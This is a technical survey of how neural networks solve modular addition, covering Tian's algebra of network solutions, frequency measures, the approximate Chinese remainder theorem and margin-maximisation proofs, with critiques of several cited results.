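Many sets of weights solve modular addition exactly. Some differ from the cosine formula only by a simple change, while others contain no single-frequency neurons.

If the right answer only has to score highest, the solutions fill regions of weight space, because the right answer still scores highest after any small enough change to the weights. Weights that produce the indicator function, up to scale and a constant, must satisfy a large system of equations with a useful algebraic structure.

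### Changes that preserve a solution

Reordering the neurons doesn't change the output, which is a sum over them. The formula in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* allows for this with a random permutation of the frequencies. With a squared activation, multiplying a neuron's u and v by a nonzero number c and dividing its w by c² doesn't change the output either. In particular, c can be −1, so the signs of u and v can both be reversed.

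Other changes alter what the individual neurons compute but preserve their sum. In a balanced group of neurons of one frequency, adding an angle a to every φ₁, b to every φ₂ and a + b to every φ₃ keeps the phases aligned. It also shifts each unwanted wave by the same angle in every neuron, so the unwanted waves still cancel. Multiplying every u in such a group by c and dividing every v by c also preserves the sum. The useful wave keeps its size because it depends on the product of u and v, while the unwanted waves change size but still add up to zero.

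Multiplying all the frequencies by an integer c that is not divisible by p gives another solution. This is equivalent to replacing x, y and j with cx, cy and cj, and j is the right answer for x and y exactly when cj is the right answer for cx and cy. If all frequencies are equally represented, the multiplication only permutes them. But it turns a single-frequency network into a different network, so the six-neuron design has 48 versions for p = 97, one for each frequency.

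### Exact solutions without sparse frequencies

All these changes turn single-frequency neurons into other single-frequency neurons. In an appendix, Morwani and colleagues construct an exact solution of a completely different kind, which memorises the table. It has two neurons for each pair (a, b):

| | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 1 at a | 1 at b | 1/4 at the answer |
| Second neuron | 1 at a | −1 at b | −1/4 at the answer |

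All other entries are zero. If the inputs are a and b, the activations are 4 and 0, so the right answer receives a score of 1. If only one input matches, both activations are 1 and their contributions cancel. If neither matches, both neurons are inactive. The whole network therefore outputs exactly the indicator function, and a network for any other table of answers can be built the same way.

This solution takes 2p² neurons, or 18,818 for p = 97. Each weight vector is a one-hot vector up to sign and scale, so it contains every non-zero frequency in equal amounts. Since a network can solve the task exactly without sparse frequencies, the need for exactness doesn't explain why training avoids this solution. Morwani and colleagues attribute it to the smaller margin.

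For addition, half as many neurons are enough. We can keep only the first neuron of each pair and set its output weight to 1. When the inputs are x and y, the neurons that match only x add 1 to the score of every candidate except x + y, because each answer occurs once in each row of the table. The neurons that match only y do the same. The neuron that matches both adds 4 to the score of x + y, so the right answer scores 4 and every other candidate scores 2.

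### The squared loss in Fourier coordinates

Tian's framework covers both the cosine solutions and this smaller memorising network. It starts from complex Fourier coefficients for each neuron:

u[x] = Σₖ U[k] e^(2πikx/p)

v[y] = Σₖ V[k] e^(2πiky/p)

w[j] = Σₖ W[k] e^(−2πikj/p)

Here k runs from 1 to p − 1, and −k means p − k. Tian leaves out k = 0, so every weight vector has mean zero. A cosine neuron of frequency k has U[k] = ½e^(iφ₁), V[k] = ½e^(iφ₂) and W[k] = ½e^(−iφ₃). Its phases are aligned exactly when the product U[k] V[k] W[k] is a positive real number.

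Squaring u[x] + v[y] and multiplying by w[j] gives products of three coefficients. Adding these products over all neurons gives the quantities that Tian calls sum potentials:

r(k₁, k₂, k) = Σᵢ Uᵢ[k₁] Vᵢ[k₂] Wᵢ[k]

rᵤ(k₁, k₂, k) = Σᵢ Uᵢ[k₁] Uᵢ[k₂] Wᵢ[k]

rᵥ(k₁, k₂, k) = Σᵢ Vᵢ[k₁] Vᵢ[k₂] Wᵢ[k]

Each sum potential determines the size of one wave in the scores. The wave in k₁x + k₂y − kj has the coefficient 2r(k₁, k₂, k). The wave in mx − kj has the coefficient X(m, k), which is the sum of rᵤ(k₁, k₂, k) over all k₁ and k₂ with k₁ + k₂ = m modulo p. The wave in my − kj has the coefficient Y(m, k), which is the same sum for rᵥ. If m = 0, both of these waves depend on j alone, so their coefficients X(0, k) and Y(0, k) are added together.

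Tian's loss divides the scores by 2p, ignores any constant added to all of them and averages the squared error over the whole table. The ideal scores then have r(k, k, k) = 1 for every k and no other waves. Since different waves are perpendicular, the loss is a sum of squares:

loss = (1/p) Σ |r(k₁, k₂, k) − δ|² + (1/(4p)) (Σ |X(m, k)|² + Σ |Y(m, k)|² + Σ |X(0, k) + Y(0, k)|²)

where δ is 1 if k₁ = k₂ = k and 0 otherwise, and m is not zero. Tian writes the same expression with the first square multiplied out.

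The loss is zero only if every square is zero, so these equations describe all the clean solutions whose weight vectors average zero. There are p²(p − 1) equations. For p = 97 that is 903,264, while the design with 194 neurons has only 55,872 coefficients, so trying to find solutions by solving the equations one at a time would be hopeless.

### Adding and multiplying networks

Tian avoids this problem by defining two operations on networks of any width. The sum of networks A and B contains the neurons of both, side by side. Their product has one neuron for each pair of a neuron from A and a neuron from B, with coefficients U[k]U′[k], V[k]V′[k] and W[k]W′[k]. Multiplying cosine neurons of the same frequency adds their phases.

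If network A has 3 neurons and network B has 2, their sum has 5 and their product has 6. The usual rules of arithmetic hold if the order of the neurons doesn't matter, except that there is no subtraction, since adding neurons can't remove existing ones. Mathematicians call such a system a semi-ring.

Every sum potential respects both operations:

r(A + B) = r(A) + r(B)

r(A × B) = r(A) · r(B)

The first rule holds because a sum over all the neurons splits into a sum over A's neurons and a sum over B's. For the second rule, the sum runs over all pairs of one neuron from A and one from B. Each term is a product of three coefficients from A and three from B, so the whole sum factors into the sum for A times the sum for B.

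If a sum potential is zero in A, it is also zero in A × B for any B. Multiplying two partial solutions therefore gives a network that removes every unwanted wave, provided that each unwanted wave is missing from at least one of them and the useful wave is present in both.

### A three-neuron and a two-neuron solution multiplied

The six-neuron design is such a product. Its first factor has three neurons of frequency k, with phases (φ₁, φ₂, φ₃) of (0°, 0°, 0°), (120°, 120°, 240°) and (240°, 240°, 120°). This factor is the design for shared input weights, which has spurious peaks at 2x and 2y.

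The other factor has two neurons, with phases (0°, 0°, 0°) and (0°, 180°, 180°). Like the pairs in the balanced design, they compute a pure product of three cosines. The table lists the sum potentials for coefficients of size 1:

| Wave | Three neurons | Two neurons | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y − j | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| x + y + j | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| x − y − j | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| x − y + j | 0 | 2 | 0 |
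| 2x − j | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2x + j | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2y − j | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2y + j | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| j | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the useful wave remains. Adding the phases of the two factors gives the six balanced neurons from the earlier example, except that three of them have the signs of u and v reversed. Dividing all the coefficients by the cube root of 6 turns the 6 into the required 1.

The complete solution places one such group for each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies side by side. This creates no new waves, because each neuron contains only one frequency. The two-neuron factor has a free angle θ. Its second neuron can have phases (θ, θ + 180°, 2θ + 180°), so there is a continuous family of six-neuron solutions even after allowing for the phase shifts described above.

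Tian also gives a recipe for finding such factors. The first step is to calculate the other sum potentials of a single neuron g whose useful sum potential is 1. For the neuron with phases (120°, 120°, 240°), these are 1 for the waves in 2x − j and 2y − j, and e^(2πi/3) or e^(−2πi/3) for the rest. The last two numbers are the roots of z² + z + 1, so the rest are removed by the three-neuron factor g × g + g + 1, where 1 stands for a neuron whose coefficients are all 1 at this frequency. A second factor is necessary because the waves in 2x − j and 2y − j have the same value as the useful one, so no polynomial in g can remove them without removing it too.

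The four-neuron groups are products of two pairs. One pair has phases (0°, 0°, 0°) and (90°, −90°, 0°), and the other has (0°, 0°, 0°) and (0°, −90°, −90°). These groups leave a wave in j, which a six-neuron group corrects through an addition to its output weights. The paper gives this addition as −(1 + i)/3 in Fourier coordinates, but with the paper's own scale factors it should be −(1 + i)/2. These additions contain other frequencies, so the output weights of the corrected neurons no longer have a single frequency.

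Tian proves that a group of this type needs at least three neurons, because one or two neurons of a single frequency cannot remove the waves in x + y + j, x − y − j and x − y + j while keeping the useful wave.

The memorising network with p² neurons is also a product. Multiplying Fourier coefficients convolves the weight vectors, so if each vector has a single peak, the positions of the peaks add. One factor has p neurons, one for each s, with peaks at s, 0 and s in u, v and w. The other has p neurons, one for each t, with peaks at 0, t and t. Their product therefore has one neuron for every pair (s, t), with peaks at s, t and s + t.

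Multiplication also generates infinitely many exact solutions from one. Tian states in Corollary 1 that multiplying any exact solution by a network with r(k, k, k) = 1 for all k gives another exact solution. This is true if each unwanted sum potential is zero. It can fail for the mixed design with groups of four and six neurons, where some nonzero potentials cancel one another, because the multiplication may scale them by different factors.

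### How many trained solutions factor

To test whether training produces these solutions, Tian trained networks of 512 neurons with the Adam optimiser on 90% of the table. He used five random seeds for each of three moduli, 10,000 passes through the data, a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁵. For each frequency, he counted the neurons with a coefficient above 0.05 and searched all their orderings for a factorisation into smaller networks. A factor counted as a match if it was within about 10% of a predicted one after normalisation.

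Every frequency in every network had exactly four or six neurons. Among the groups that factored, the types were as follows:

| | p = 23 | p = 71 | p = 127 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies per network | 11 | 35 | 63 |
| Four neurons, as predicted | 47.1% | 72.6% | 83.0% |
| Six neurons, standard form | 39.8% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| Six neurons, variant form | 11.3% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Other factors | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.7% |

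Factoring failed for 5.7% of the six-neuron groups for p = 23 and 1.5% of the four-neuron groups for p = 127. The 5.7% is an average over the five runs, and its reported error is consistent with two failures among seven groups in a single run. Counting both kinds of exception, the theory accounts for about 95% of all groups for p = 23 and about 98% for the two larger moduli. Tian attributes most of the mismatches to incomplete training and near misses.

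The variant form has more freedom in its phases and can also supply the correction for the four-neuron groups. Its share falls as p grows, but the number per network barely changes, at about 1.2, 1.4 and 1.4. (For p = 127 the paper gives 1.26, but 2.25% of 63 is 1.4.) This nearly constant number fits the mixed design, which needs only one group to supply the correction.

Tian also ran a smaller experiment to test what the individual conditions do. With p = 7 and 20 neurons, training produced exactly six neurons for each of the three frequencies. Tian then removed the terms with X(m, k) and Y(m, k) for non-zero m from the loss, so the waves in 2x − j and 2y − j no longer counted as errors. With this change, training produced exactly three neurons per frequency, in the form of the three-neuron factor.

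Some products that the algebra allows never appeared in the trained networks, and the free phases clustered around symmetric values instead of spreading evenly. Tian does not explain either observation.

### Weight decay and extra width

Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which depends on how many neurons share a frequency. If n neurons contribute equally to r(k, k, k) = 1, each coefficient has size n^(−1/3), and the squares of the three coefficients sum to 3n^(1/3) over all n neurons. This sum is therefore about 13% lower for groups of four than for groups of six, before any correction. The memorising network uses all p² neurons for every frequency, so for p = 97 its total is 11.6 times that of the six-neuron design.

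Tian's Theorem 5 shows that if a large exact solution is the product of a smaller exact solution and some other network, then a path of zero loss leads from the large solution to the smaller one, with the surplus neurons switched off. Weight decay can push the network along this path without causing errors. But Tian has not proved that such a path leads from the memorising network to a cosine solution. The comparison of squared weights shows which of the two weight decay favours, but not that training can get from one to the other.

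The correction also adds to the sum of squared weights, which may explain why the trained networks contain more six-neuron groups than necessary. For p = 127 there were about ten per network, while the smallest mixed design has one. If several groups share the correction equally and each balances the sizes of its input and output weights, the sum varies by only about 0.5% between one group and ten. For all these designs, it is about 9% lower than with six neurons for every frequency. Weight decay therefore clearly favours a mixture but puts almost no pressure on the network to reduce the number of six-neuron groups to one.

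In the experiments, stronger weight decay tended to produce smaller groups, until all the weights collapsed to zero. Changing the width from 256 to 2,048 neurons made little difference, and groups of four and six neurons still dominated. A trained network evidently doesn't use its extra neurons to build larger groups.

Extra width may still help at the start of training. Tian's Theorem 6 assumes random Gaussian starting weights and a simplified loss with only the r(k₁, k₂, k) terms. In general, changing the weights to improve one sum potential also changes others. These side effects have random phases in different neurons, so they average out as the width grows, and in the limit each sum potential changes independently. The theorem applies only at the start of training, before the neurons have specialised. *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training*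 (2025) extends the algebra itself to infinite width by defining addition and multiplication for continuous distributions of neurons. The sum potentials preserve these operations too, so partial solutions can still be multiplied into complete ones.

### Where the algebra applies

The framework depends on the squared activation, which makes every term in the scores a product of exactly three coefficients. For other smooth activations, Tian suggests a Taylor expansion, which would add sum potentials with more factors. A cubic term, for example, would add products of four coefficients. The new potentials would still respect addition and multiplication, but a complete solution would have to satisfy many more conditions. ReLU has no Taylor expansion at zero, so the extension does not cover it.

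Tian also modified the usual squared loss for theoretical convenience, to avoid interference from the constant frequency, as He and colleagues point out. With cross-entropy, the network can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its weights, so no finite weights have zero loss and the equations above no longer identify the minima. The theory averages over the complete table. If some pairs are missing, the waves are no longer perpendicular on the remaining ones, and the loss doesn't split into separate squares. Tian withheld only 10% of the pairs in his experiments, and he says the work does not directly address grokking.

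The task can use any commutative group, such as addition with several moduli at once. A frequency is then a list of numbers, one for each modulus. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that when two-layer networks are trained on the full table for such a task, each neuron also ends up with one such frequency.

Non-commutative groups, such as the permutations of three or more objects, require matrices in place of single waves. A product of matrix entries does not split into separate factors for x, y and j in the same way, so Tian's conditions do not carry over directly. Morwani and colleagues cover some of these groups, but they use an argument about margins instead of an algebra of solutions.

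## How closely trained networks match the formulas

A network that adds perfectly has not necessarily learned the cosine formula. A memorised table and straight ramps also solve the task, and Swaroop proves that ReLU networks built from square waves almost surely reach perfect accuracy as their width grows. Only the weights can show whether a network matches the formula. A full match has six parts:

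1. Each weight vector has a single frequency.
2. A neuron's input and output weights have the same frequency.
3. The phases are aligned, so φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, or ψ = 2φ if the inputs share their weights.
4. Within each frequency, the phases are spread evenly enough for the unwanted waves to cancel.
5. The neurons have weights of similar magnitude.
6. All (p − 1)/2 frequencies are present.

Individual trained neurons usually resemble the formula, but the spread of the phases and the number of frequencies vary much more from network to network.

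### The inverse participation ratio

To measure how close a weight vector is to a single frequency, Gromov borrowed a number from physics, the inverse participation ratio (IPR). If the vector has the Fourier coefficients c₀ to c₍ₚ₋₁₎, then

IPR = Σ |cₖ|⁴ / (Σ |cₖ|²)²

Each coefficient's share is its square divided by the sum of all the squares, and the IPR is the sum of the squared shares. It is 1 if only one coefficient is nonzero and 1/p if all p coefficients have the same magnitude.

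The value for a pure cosine depends on the convention. With complex coefficients, a cosine of frequency k has two equal ones, at k and p − k, so its IPR is ¼ + ¼ = ½. He and colleagues instead use separate real coefficients for the sine and the cosine. A wave with phase φ then has the shares cos² φ and sin² φ, and

IPR = cos⁴ φ + sin⁴ φ = ¾ + ¼ cos 4φ

Shifting a pure cosine sideways changes its inverse participation ratio (IPR) but not its frequency. The IPR ranges from ½ to 1 and averages ¾ over evenly spread phases. Adding the sine and cosine shares of each frequency before squaring would give an IPR of 1 for every pure cosine.

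Random weights do not have a perfectly flat spectrum, because some coefficients are larger than others by chance. For independent, normally distributed weights, the average IPR is therefore two to four times 1/p, which is 0.010 for p = 97:

| Coefficients | Pure cosine | Random weights, p = 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex | 0.5 | 0.020 |
| Real, sine and cosine separate | 0.5 to 1, average 0.75 | 0.030 |
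| Sine and cosine combined | 1 | 0.040 |

An inverse participation ratio (IPR) of 0.5 can mean a perfect cosine under one convention and a mixture of frequencies under another. The IPR can also be used to detect a square wave, which has some of its power at higher odd multiples of its main frequency. A square wave's IPR is about 0.33 when computed with complex coefficients.

The IPR covers only the first item on the list. Doshi and colleagues average the IPRs of u, v and w to get one value per neuron, but a neuron with a different pure frequency in each vector would still get the maximum value. So would every neuron in a network whose phases are all zero, even though that network always outputs 0.

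### Phases, width and the remaining gap

Gromov made the first comparison with trained weights, using a squared activation and p = 97. For each neuron he calculated φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃, which is zero when the phases are aligned. The values clustered strongly around zero, whereas unrelated phases would have produced a flat histogram. Nothing in the architecture links the three phases. The clustering was tighter with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay, than with plain gradient descent.

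He also found that networks trained with either optimiser on half the table reached 100% test accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula with random phases needed, because training had tuned the phases. The trained network's scores for candidate 6 also lacked the weak extra peaks that random phases produce.

For the fourth item, the balanced designs are a better standard than the random-phase formula because they are closer to what an optimiser can achieve. In Tian's experiments, which used a squared activation and weight decay, every frequency had exactly four or six neurons.

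The frequencies matched less well. The average IPR rose from the start of training and began to rise faster at about the time of grokking. It kept rising after test accuracy reached 100%, then levelled off below the exact formula's value. Gromov attributes the gap to noise in the weights and reports that more training and more data reduce it.

A little noise noticeably lowers the IPR. If the main frequency accounts for a share s of the sum of squares and the rest is spread thinly, the IPR computed with complex coefficients is about s²/2. For example, a neuron with 90% of its power at one frequency has an IPR of about 0.41 instead of 0.5.

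An average could also hide a mixture of perfect cosines and random vectors. In a later experiment with the same task and modulus, Doshi and colleagues plotted every neuron's IPR before and after grokking and found that the whole distribution shifted towards high values.

### A closer match in a wide ReLU network

He et al. checked all six items in their network of 512 ReLU neurons for p = 23. They found that each neuron had a single frequency in both layers. The phases were also aligned, since the points lay along the diagonal when they plotted the output phase ψ against 2φ. All 11 frequencies were present, averaging about 47 neurons each.

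To test the spread of the phases, He and colleagues multiplied the phases of one frequency group by 1, 2, 3 and 4 and averaged the cosines and sines of the results. All the averages were close to zero. The multiples 2 and 4 matter most because the cancellation with a squared activation depends on them. However, 47 independent random phases would also give averages of only about 0.1. The test therefore rules out phases that crowd together on one side of the circle, but it does not show that training spaced them more evenly than chance would. They describe the phases as approximately independent and uniform.

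The magnitudes matched as well. Both the input and the output magnitudes were close to their averages, so no neuron dominated the scores.

This close agreement depends on the network's width and activation function. He and colleagues state the results on phases and magnitudes only for wide networks. They also report that training with a squared activation is often unstable, because a few neurons whose phases start out well aligned grow much faster than the others and dominate the output. The algebra is simplest for the squared activation, but in their experiments networks trained with ReLU had weights closer to the formula.

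ReLU neurons also depart slightly from a single frequency. When He and colleagues started each neuron with only one frequency k, small amounts of other frequencies appeared during training. The input weights gained 3k, 5k and higher odd multiples, as in a square wave, while the output weights gained 2k, 3k and others. Their Proposition 6.3 instead restricts the output weights to odd multiples, contrary to this observation. The error is in the proposition, which swaps the two layers, because in their approximation for small weights the gradient for the output weights is proportional to |cos(πkj/p + φ)|, which contains every multiple of k.

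Neurons of this kind also appear in models that do more than add two numbers. *Assign and Add* examines a model trained on compositional arithmetic and compares the input to one of its second-layer neurons with Gromov's formula for frequency 11.

In *Assign and Add* (2026), one selected neuron matches the formula almost perfectly over all pairs of numbers, but a single selected example doesn't show how common such neurons are.

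### Networks that use only a few frequencies

The sixth item does not hold in many architectures. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained fully connected networks and transformers with up to four layers. Networks with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer learned all the frequencies, of which there are 29 to 33 for moduli from 59 to 66. Adding a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding sharply reduced the number. The effect of the embedding explains why earlier studies of transformers found only a handful of frequencies.

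The number of frequencies also grew very slowly with the modulus. McCracken and colleagues trained fully connected networks for moduli from 3 to 4,999 and transformers for moduli from 7 to 4,013, and the frequency counts closely followed logarithmic curves.

A short probability argument explains why so few frequencies can be enough. Suppose a network adds m waves of the form cos(2πk(x + y − j)/p), with each frequency k chosen at random. The right answer scores m. At any wrong candidate, the cosines average about zero, and the probability that nearly all of them are close to 1 falls exponentially with m. Since there are p − 1 wrong candidates, m has to grow only in proportion to log p to make it unlikely that any of them scores close to m.

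Theorem 4.7 of McCracken and colleagues puts numbers on this. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other candidate by more than δm if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For ρ = ½ and δ = 0.156, the condition becomes m > ln p, which is about 4.6 for p = 97. Five random frequencies therefore have at least an even chance of giving a lead above 0.78, while all 48 frequencies give a lead of 48.5. The proof uses approximations, including 1 − cos z ≈ z²/2, which overstates the lead, so the constants are estimates. The logarithmic growth does not depend on them.

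The theorem shows that about log p frequencies are enough for a reasonable lead, but not that training should stop there, since more frequencies would increase the lead further. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why depth or an embedding reduces the number of frequencies.

### The approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken and colleagues propose that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem says that the remainders for several moduli with no common factors determine a number smaller than the product of the moduli. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. You can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately and combining the results. The numbers with the same remainder form a coset. If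 the two results are 3 and 10, the cosets are {3, 10, 17, …} and {10, 23, 36, …}, and the answer is 10, the only number from 0 to 90 in both.

For the modulus 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every 6 integers, so it has the same value at every number in a coset, the set of numbers with the same remainder modulo 6. For the prime modulus 67, a wave of the same frequency has no such exact repeats, but a step of 6 integers moves it through 66/67 of a turn, almost back to where it was. Numbers a few such steps apart therefore have nearly the same value, and McCracken and colleagues call a set of them an approximate coset.

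On this account, each frequency gives high scores to an approximate coset that contains the right answer. Only the right answer scores high on every frequency, so it stands out when the scores are added. Two frequencies did much better than one for p = 97 for the same reason.

The description therefore fits both the cosine-sum identity, which adds the waves of all (p − 1)/2 frequencies, and a network with an embedding, which adds a few of them. It also fits the Clock and the Pizza, because both combine several frequencies in this way. They differ in how they compute each wave and in how its strength depends on x − y.

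The claim is hard to test because the definition of an approximate coset sets no limit on its size. The positive half of a cosine, for example, covers about half of the integers, while an exact coset modulo 7 covers only a seventh. McCracken and colleagues prove that the neurons are active only on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that every sinusoidal function satisfies this theorem. Most of the evidence for the algorithm is therefore evidence that the neurons compute sinusoidal functions.

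The evidence is mixed on whether networks prefer frequencies that pick out exact cosets, which would be a stronger link to the Chinese remainder theorem. Networks trained with modulus 66 did prefer such frequencies. For 91 = 7 × 13, the frequencies found across 100,000 random seeds were evenly distributed, as they were for the prime 89. The paper treats both results as support. Networks with composite moduli also often learned only one frequency with exact cosets, alongside others without them, so they were not using the exact theorem.

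The frequencies within one network are not quite random. For modulus 91, a network with frequency 7 was less likely to also have frequency 14. These two frequencies work poorly together because a candidate answer that nearly matches on one wave also nearly matches on a wave of twice the frequency.

### Replacing trained neurons with fitted waves

McCracken and colleagues tested the match directly by replacing the inputs to trained neurons with fitted waves, in fully connected networks with one to four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. In the first layer, they fitted each neuron's input with a sine wave in each of the two integers. In later layers, they used sums of such waves, with the frequencies from the first layer. They trained ten networks for each combination of learning rate and weight decay, and counted a combination as a success only if all ten kept 100% accuracy after the replacement.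 A large share of the combinations succeeded. In transformers, the same replacement worked well only in the first layer. Later layers also contained waves in the sum x + y, so the fits there needed additional terms.

Wider networks fit the formulas better. McCracken and colleagues compared networks with 512 to 16,384 neurons for modulus 59, and the smaller secondary frequencies faded as width increased.

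Unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that the formulas fit closely. In another experiment, they multiplied every weight in a group of neurons by a random factor, typically changing it by around 20%, and the loss remained stable. A network that works with this much noise would also work with formulas that fit imperfectly. The error of a few per cent that Yip and colleagues measured against the ideal integral is more informative.

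Some neurons do not fit a single wave. In about a quarter of their runs, McCracken and colleagues found neurons that combined several multiples of one frequency, such as 7, 14, 21, 28, 35 and 42 for the modulus 91. In the network they examined, these neurons came in groups of four, and removing a whole group hardly affected accuracy. The phases of the ordinary neurons formed an even grid only about half the time, and the researchers could not say what determined whether they did.

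The scores can also contain much more than the useful waves. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) fits a trigonometric function to the training-pair scores of networks trained on addition modulo 31. For the reference network, the fitted function gave the right answer for every held-out pair in every run, yet it explained only 57% of the variance in the network's scores. For networks trained with two other learning rules, the fitted functions explained 42% and 90% of the variance.

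A network can follow its formula even when the fit explains a low percentage of the variance. For example, the factor |cos(πk(x − y)/p)| in a ReLU network with shared input weights averages 2/π and its square averages ½, so a fit without it can explain at most (2/π)²/½, or 81%, of the variance. The paper obtained the same figure for an artificial Pizza. But this factor cannot account for the 43% left unexplained in the reference network, because adding Pizza terms to the fit raised the explained share by at most 0.12 percentage points, compared with 19 for the artificial Pizza.

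## Margin maximisation as a reason for single-frequency neurons

Most neurons in trained networks have a single dominant frequency, although a network can solve the task exactly without such neurons. One explanation is that single-frequency neurons give the largest margin for weights of a given size. Morwani and colleagues prove this for the squared activation.

### Why the loss favours a large margin

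With a squared activation, multiplying every weight by c multiplies every score, and therefore the margin, by c³, so margins are comparable only between networks with the same weight norm. The normalised margin is the margin after rescaling the weights to norm 1, which equals the original margin divided by the cube of the original norm.

Suppose training minimises the average cross-entropy loss plus λ times some power of the weights' norm. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) prove in *Regularization Matters* that as λ goes to zero, the normalised margin of the global minimum tends to the largest value that any weights can reach. The theorem covers networks of any depth and width, provided they are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the scores by a fixed power of c. It also requires that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly.

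The reason is the exponential in the cross-entropy. If the right answer leads by m on the worst pair, the average loss is between log(1 + e^(−m))/p² and log(1 + (p − 1)e^(−m)). Two networks with a cubed norm of 100,000 and normalised margins of 0.0002 and 0.0003 have margins of 20 and 30, so their values of e^(−m) differ by a factor of about 22,000. As the penalty weakens, the optimal weights grow and this ratio increases without limit, while the factors that depend on p stay the same, so eventually only the normalised margin matters.

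### A norm for a cubic network

The answer depends on how we measure the size of the weights. Morwani and colleagues first take the ordinary length of each neuron's weights and then combine the neurons through their cubes:

nᵢ = √(‖uᵢ‖² + ‖vᵢ‖² + ‖wᵢ‖²)

norm = (Σᵢ nᵢ³)^(1/3)

This is the L₂,₃ norm. (Edelman and colleagues leave out the cube root in a footnote, but the theorem allows any positive power of the norm in the penalty, so the limit is the same.)

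The cube in the L₂,₃ norm matches how a neuron's output scales. Doubling a neuron's weights multiplies both its output and nᵢ³ by eight. We can therefore replace one neuron with eight copies at half the scale without changing the scores or the norm. The same replacement would double the sum of squares, which ordinary weight decay penalises, so weight decay favours networks that concentrate their weight in few neurons. The proof needs a norm that the replacement leaves unchanged, because it first finds the best neuron and then has to spread the norm over many neurons of that kind.

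A ReLU neuron's output grows only with the square of its weights, so the matching norm for a ReLU network is the ordinary one.

### From the worst pair to a single neuron

The margin is hard to maximise directly because it depends on the worst pair of inputs and, for that pair, the strongest wrong answer. All the neurons together determine which pair is worst and which wrong answer is strongest. The proof instead uses averages over input pairs and wrong answers.

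It begins with the guess that all p² pairs count equally. The guess is natural because no pair is special. Adding a constant to x only shifts the entries of u and the answer, which doesn't change the size of the weights. The average lead over all pairs is at least as large as the lead on the worst pair. The next step replaces the strongest wrong score with the average of the p − 1 wrong scores, which can only increase the lead further. Together,

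margin ≤ average over all pairs of (right score − average wrong score)

The right-hand side, the average margin, contains no minimum or maximum, so it is a sum of separate contributions from the neurons. Each contribution is nᵢ³ times what that neuron would contribute if scaled to length 1. Let B be the most that any neuron of length 1 can contribute. In a network of norm 1, the cubes nᵢ³ add up to 1, so the average margin is at most B, and therefore the margin is too.

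### The best neuron has one frequency

A neuron's activation is (u[x] + v[y])² = u[x]² + v[y]² + 2u[x]v[y]. The first term has no effect on the average margin. If x is fixed and y runs through all its values, the right answer x + y runs through all the candidates, so u[x]² changes the scores of right and wrong answers equally on average. The same is true of v[y]², so only the product 2u[x]v[y] affects the average margin.

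Now write u, v and w as sums of waves, with amplitudes aₖ, bₖ and cₖ at frequency k. Products of waves with different frequencies average to zero over the table, which leaves

contribution = p/(2(p − 1)) · Σₖ aₖ bₖ cₖ cos(φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃)

where φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are the phases of u, v and w at frequency k. The squared length of the neuron is (p/2) · Σₖ (aₖ² + bₖ² + cₖ²), plus the part due to the constants in u, v and w. Those constants add to the length but contribute nothing, so the best neuron has none.

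The phases do not affect the length, so the best neuron has φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃ (phase alignment), which makes every cosine 1.

It remains to divide the squared length among the frequencies. Let sₖ be the share of frequency k. For a given share, the product aₖbₖcₖ is largest when the three amplitudes are equal, and it is then proportional to sₖ^(3/2). The exponent is greater than 1, so concentrating the length pays:

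| Division of the squared length | Contribution, relative to one frequency |
|---|---|
| All on one frequency | 1 |
| Half on each of two | 0.71 |
| A quarter on each of four | 0.50 |
| Equally on all 48 (p = 97) | 0.14 |

The best neuron thus has a single frequency, the same one in all three weight vectors, with equal amplitudes and aligned phases. Its contribution is

B = √(2/27) / ((p − 1)√p)

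whichever frequency it has. The last row of the table also explains why memorising networks do badly. Their one-hot weight vectors spread evenly over the frequencies, and for p = 97 their normalised margin is about a seventh of B.

### Combining neurons until every pair has the same margin

A single neuron of this kind reaches B on average, but it gives the same answer for every pair, so it is right for only one pair in p. The margin itself reaches B only if both averages equal the values they replaced, which means that every pair has the same lead and that all the wrong answers for each pair tie.

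Morwani and colleagues achieve this with eight neurons per frequency. They expand cos(2πk(x + y − j)/p) into four products, each with one factor for x, one for y and one for j, and use a pair of squared neurons to compute each product. With all (p − 1)/2 frequencies present, the network outputs the indicator function, up to scale and a constant, so its margin is exactly B. Their proof takes the sum of the cosines over frequencies to be 0 for wrong answers, but it is −1/2. A sum of 0 would give a margin of only B(p − 1)/p.

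Their Theorem 7 follows. With at least 4(p − 1) neurons, the largest normalised margin is B, and every network that reaches it has two properties:

- Each neuron's three weight vectors are cosines of one frequency with equal amplitudes and aligned phases.
- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 occurs in at least one neuron.

The first property holds for every optimum because even one neuron of any other shape would reduce the average margin below B. The second holds because single-frequency neurons can produce a clean indicator only if every frequency is present. A clean indicator also requires each frequency to account for the same share of Σ nᵢ³.

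The width of 4(p − 1) is sufficient but not necessary. The design with six balanced neurons per frequency also uses only neurons of the best shape and outputs a clean indicator, so it reaches the same margin with 3(p − 1) neurons.

For this task, the global minimum consists of single-frequency neurons for any penalty λ, not only as λ goes to zero, unless λ is so large that setting all the weights to zero is better. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the gaps between the right score and the wrong ones, so for a given average gap it is lowest when all the gaps are equal. The average gap is at most B times the cube of the L₂,₃ norm. The networks in the theorem reach this limit with equal gaps, so they have the lowest loss of all networks with the same norm.

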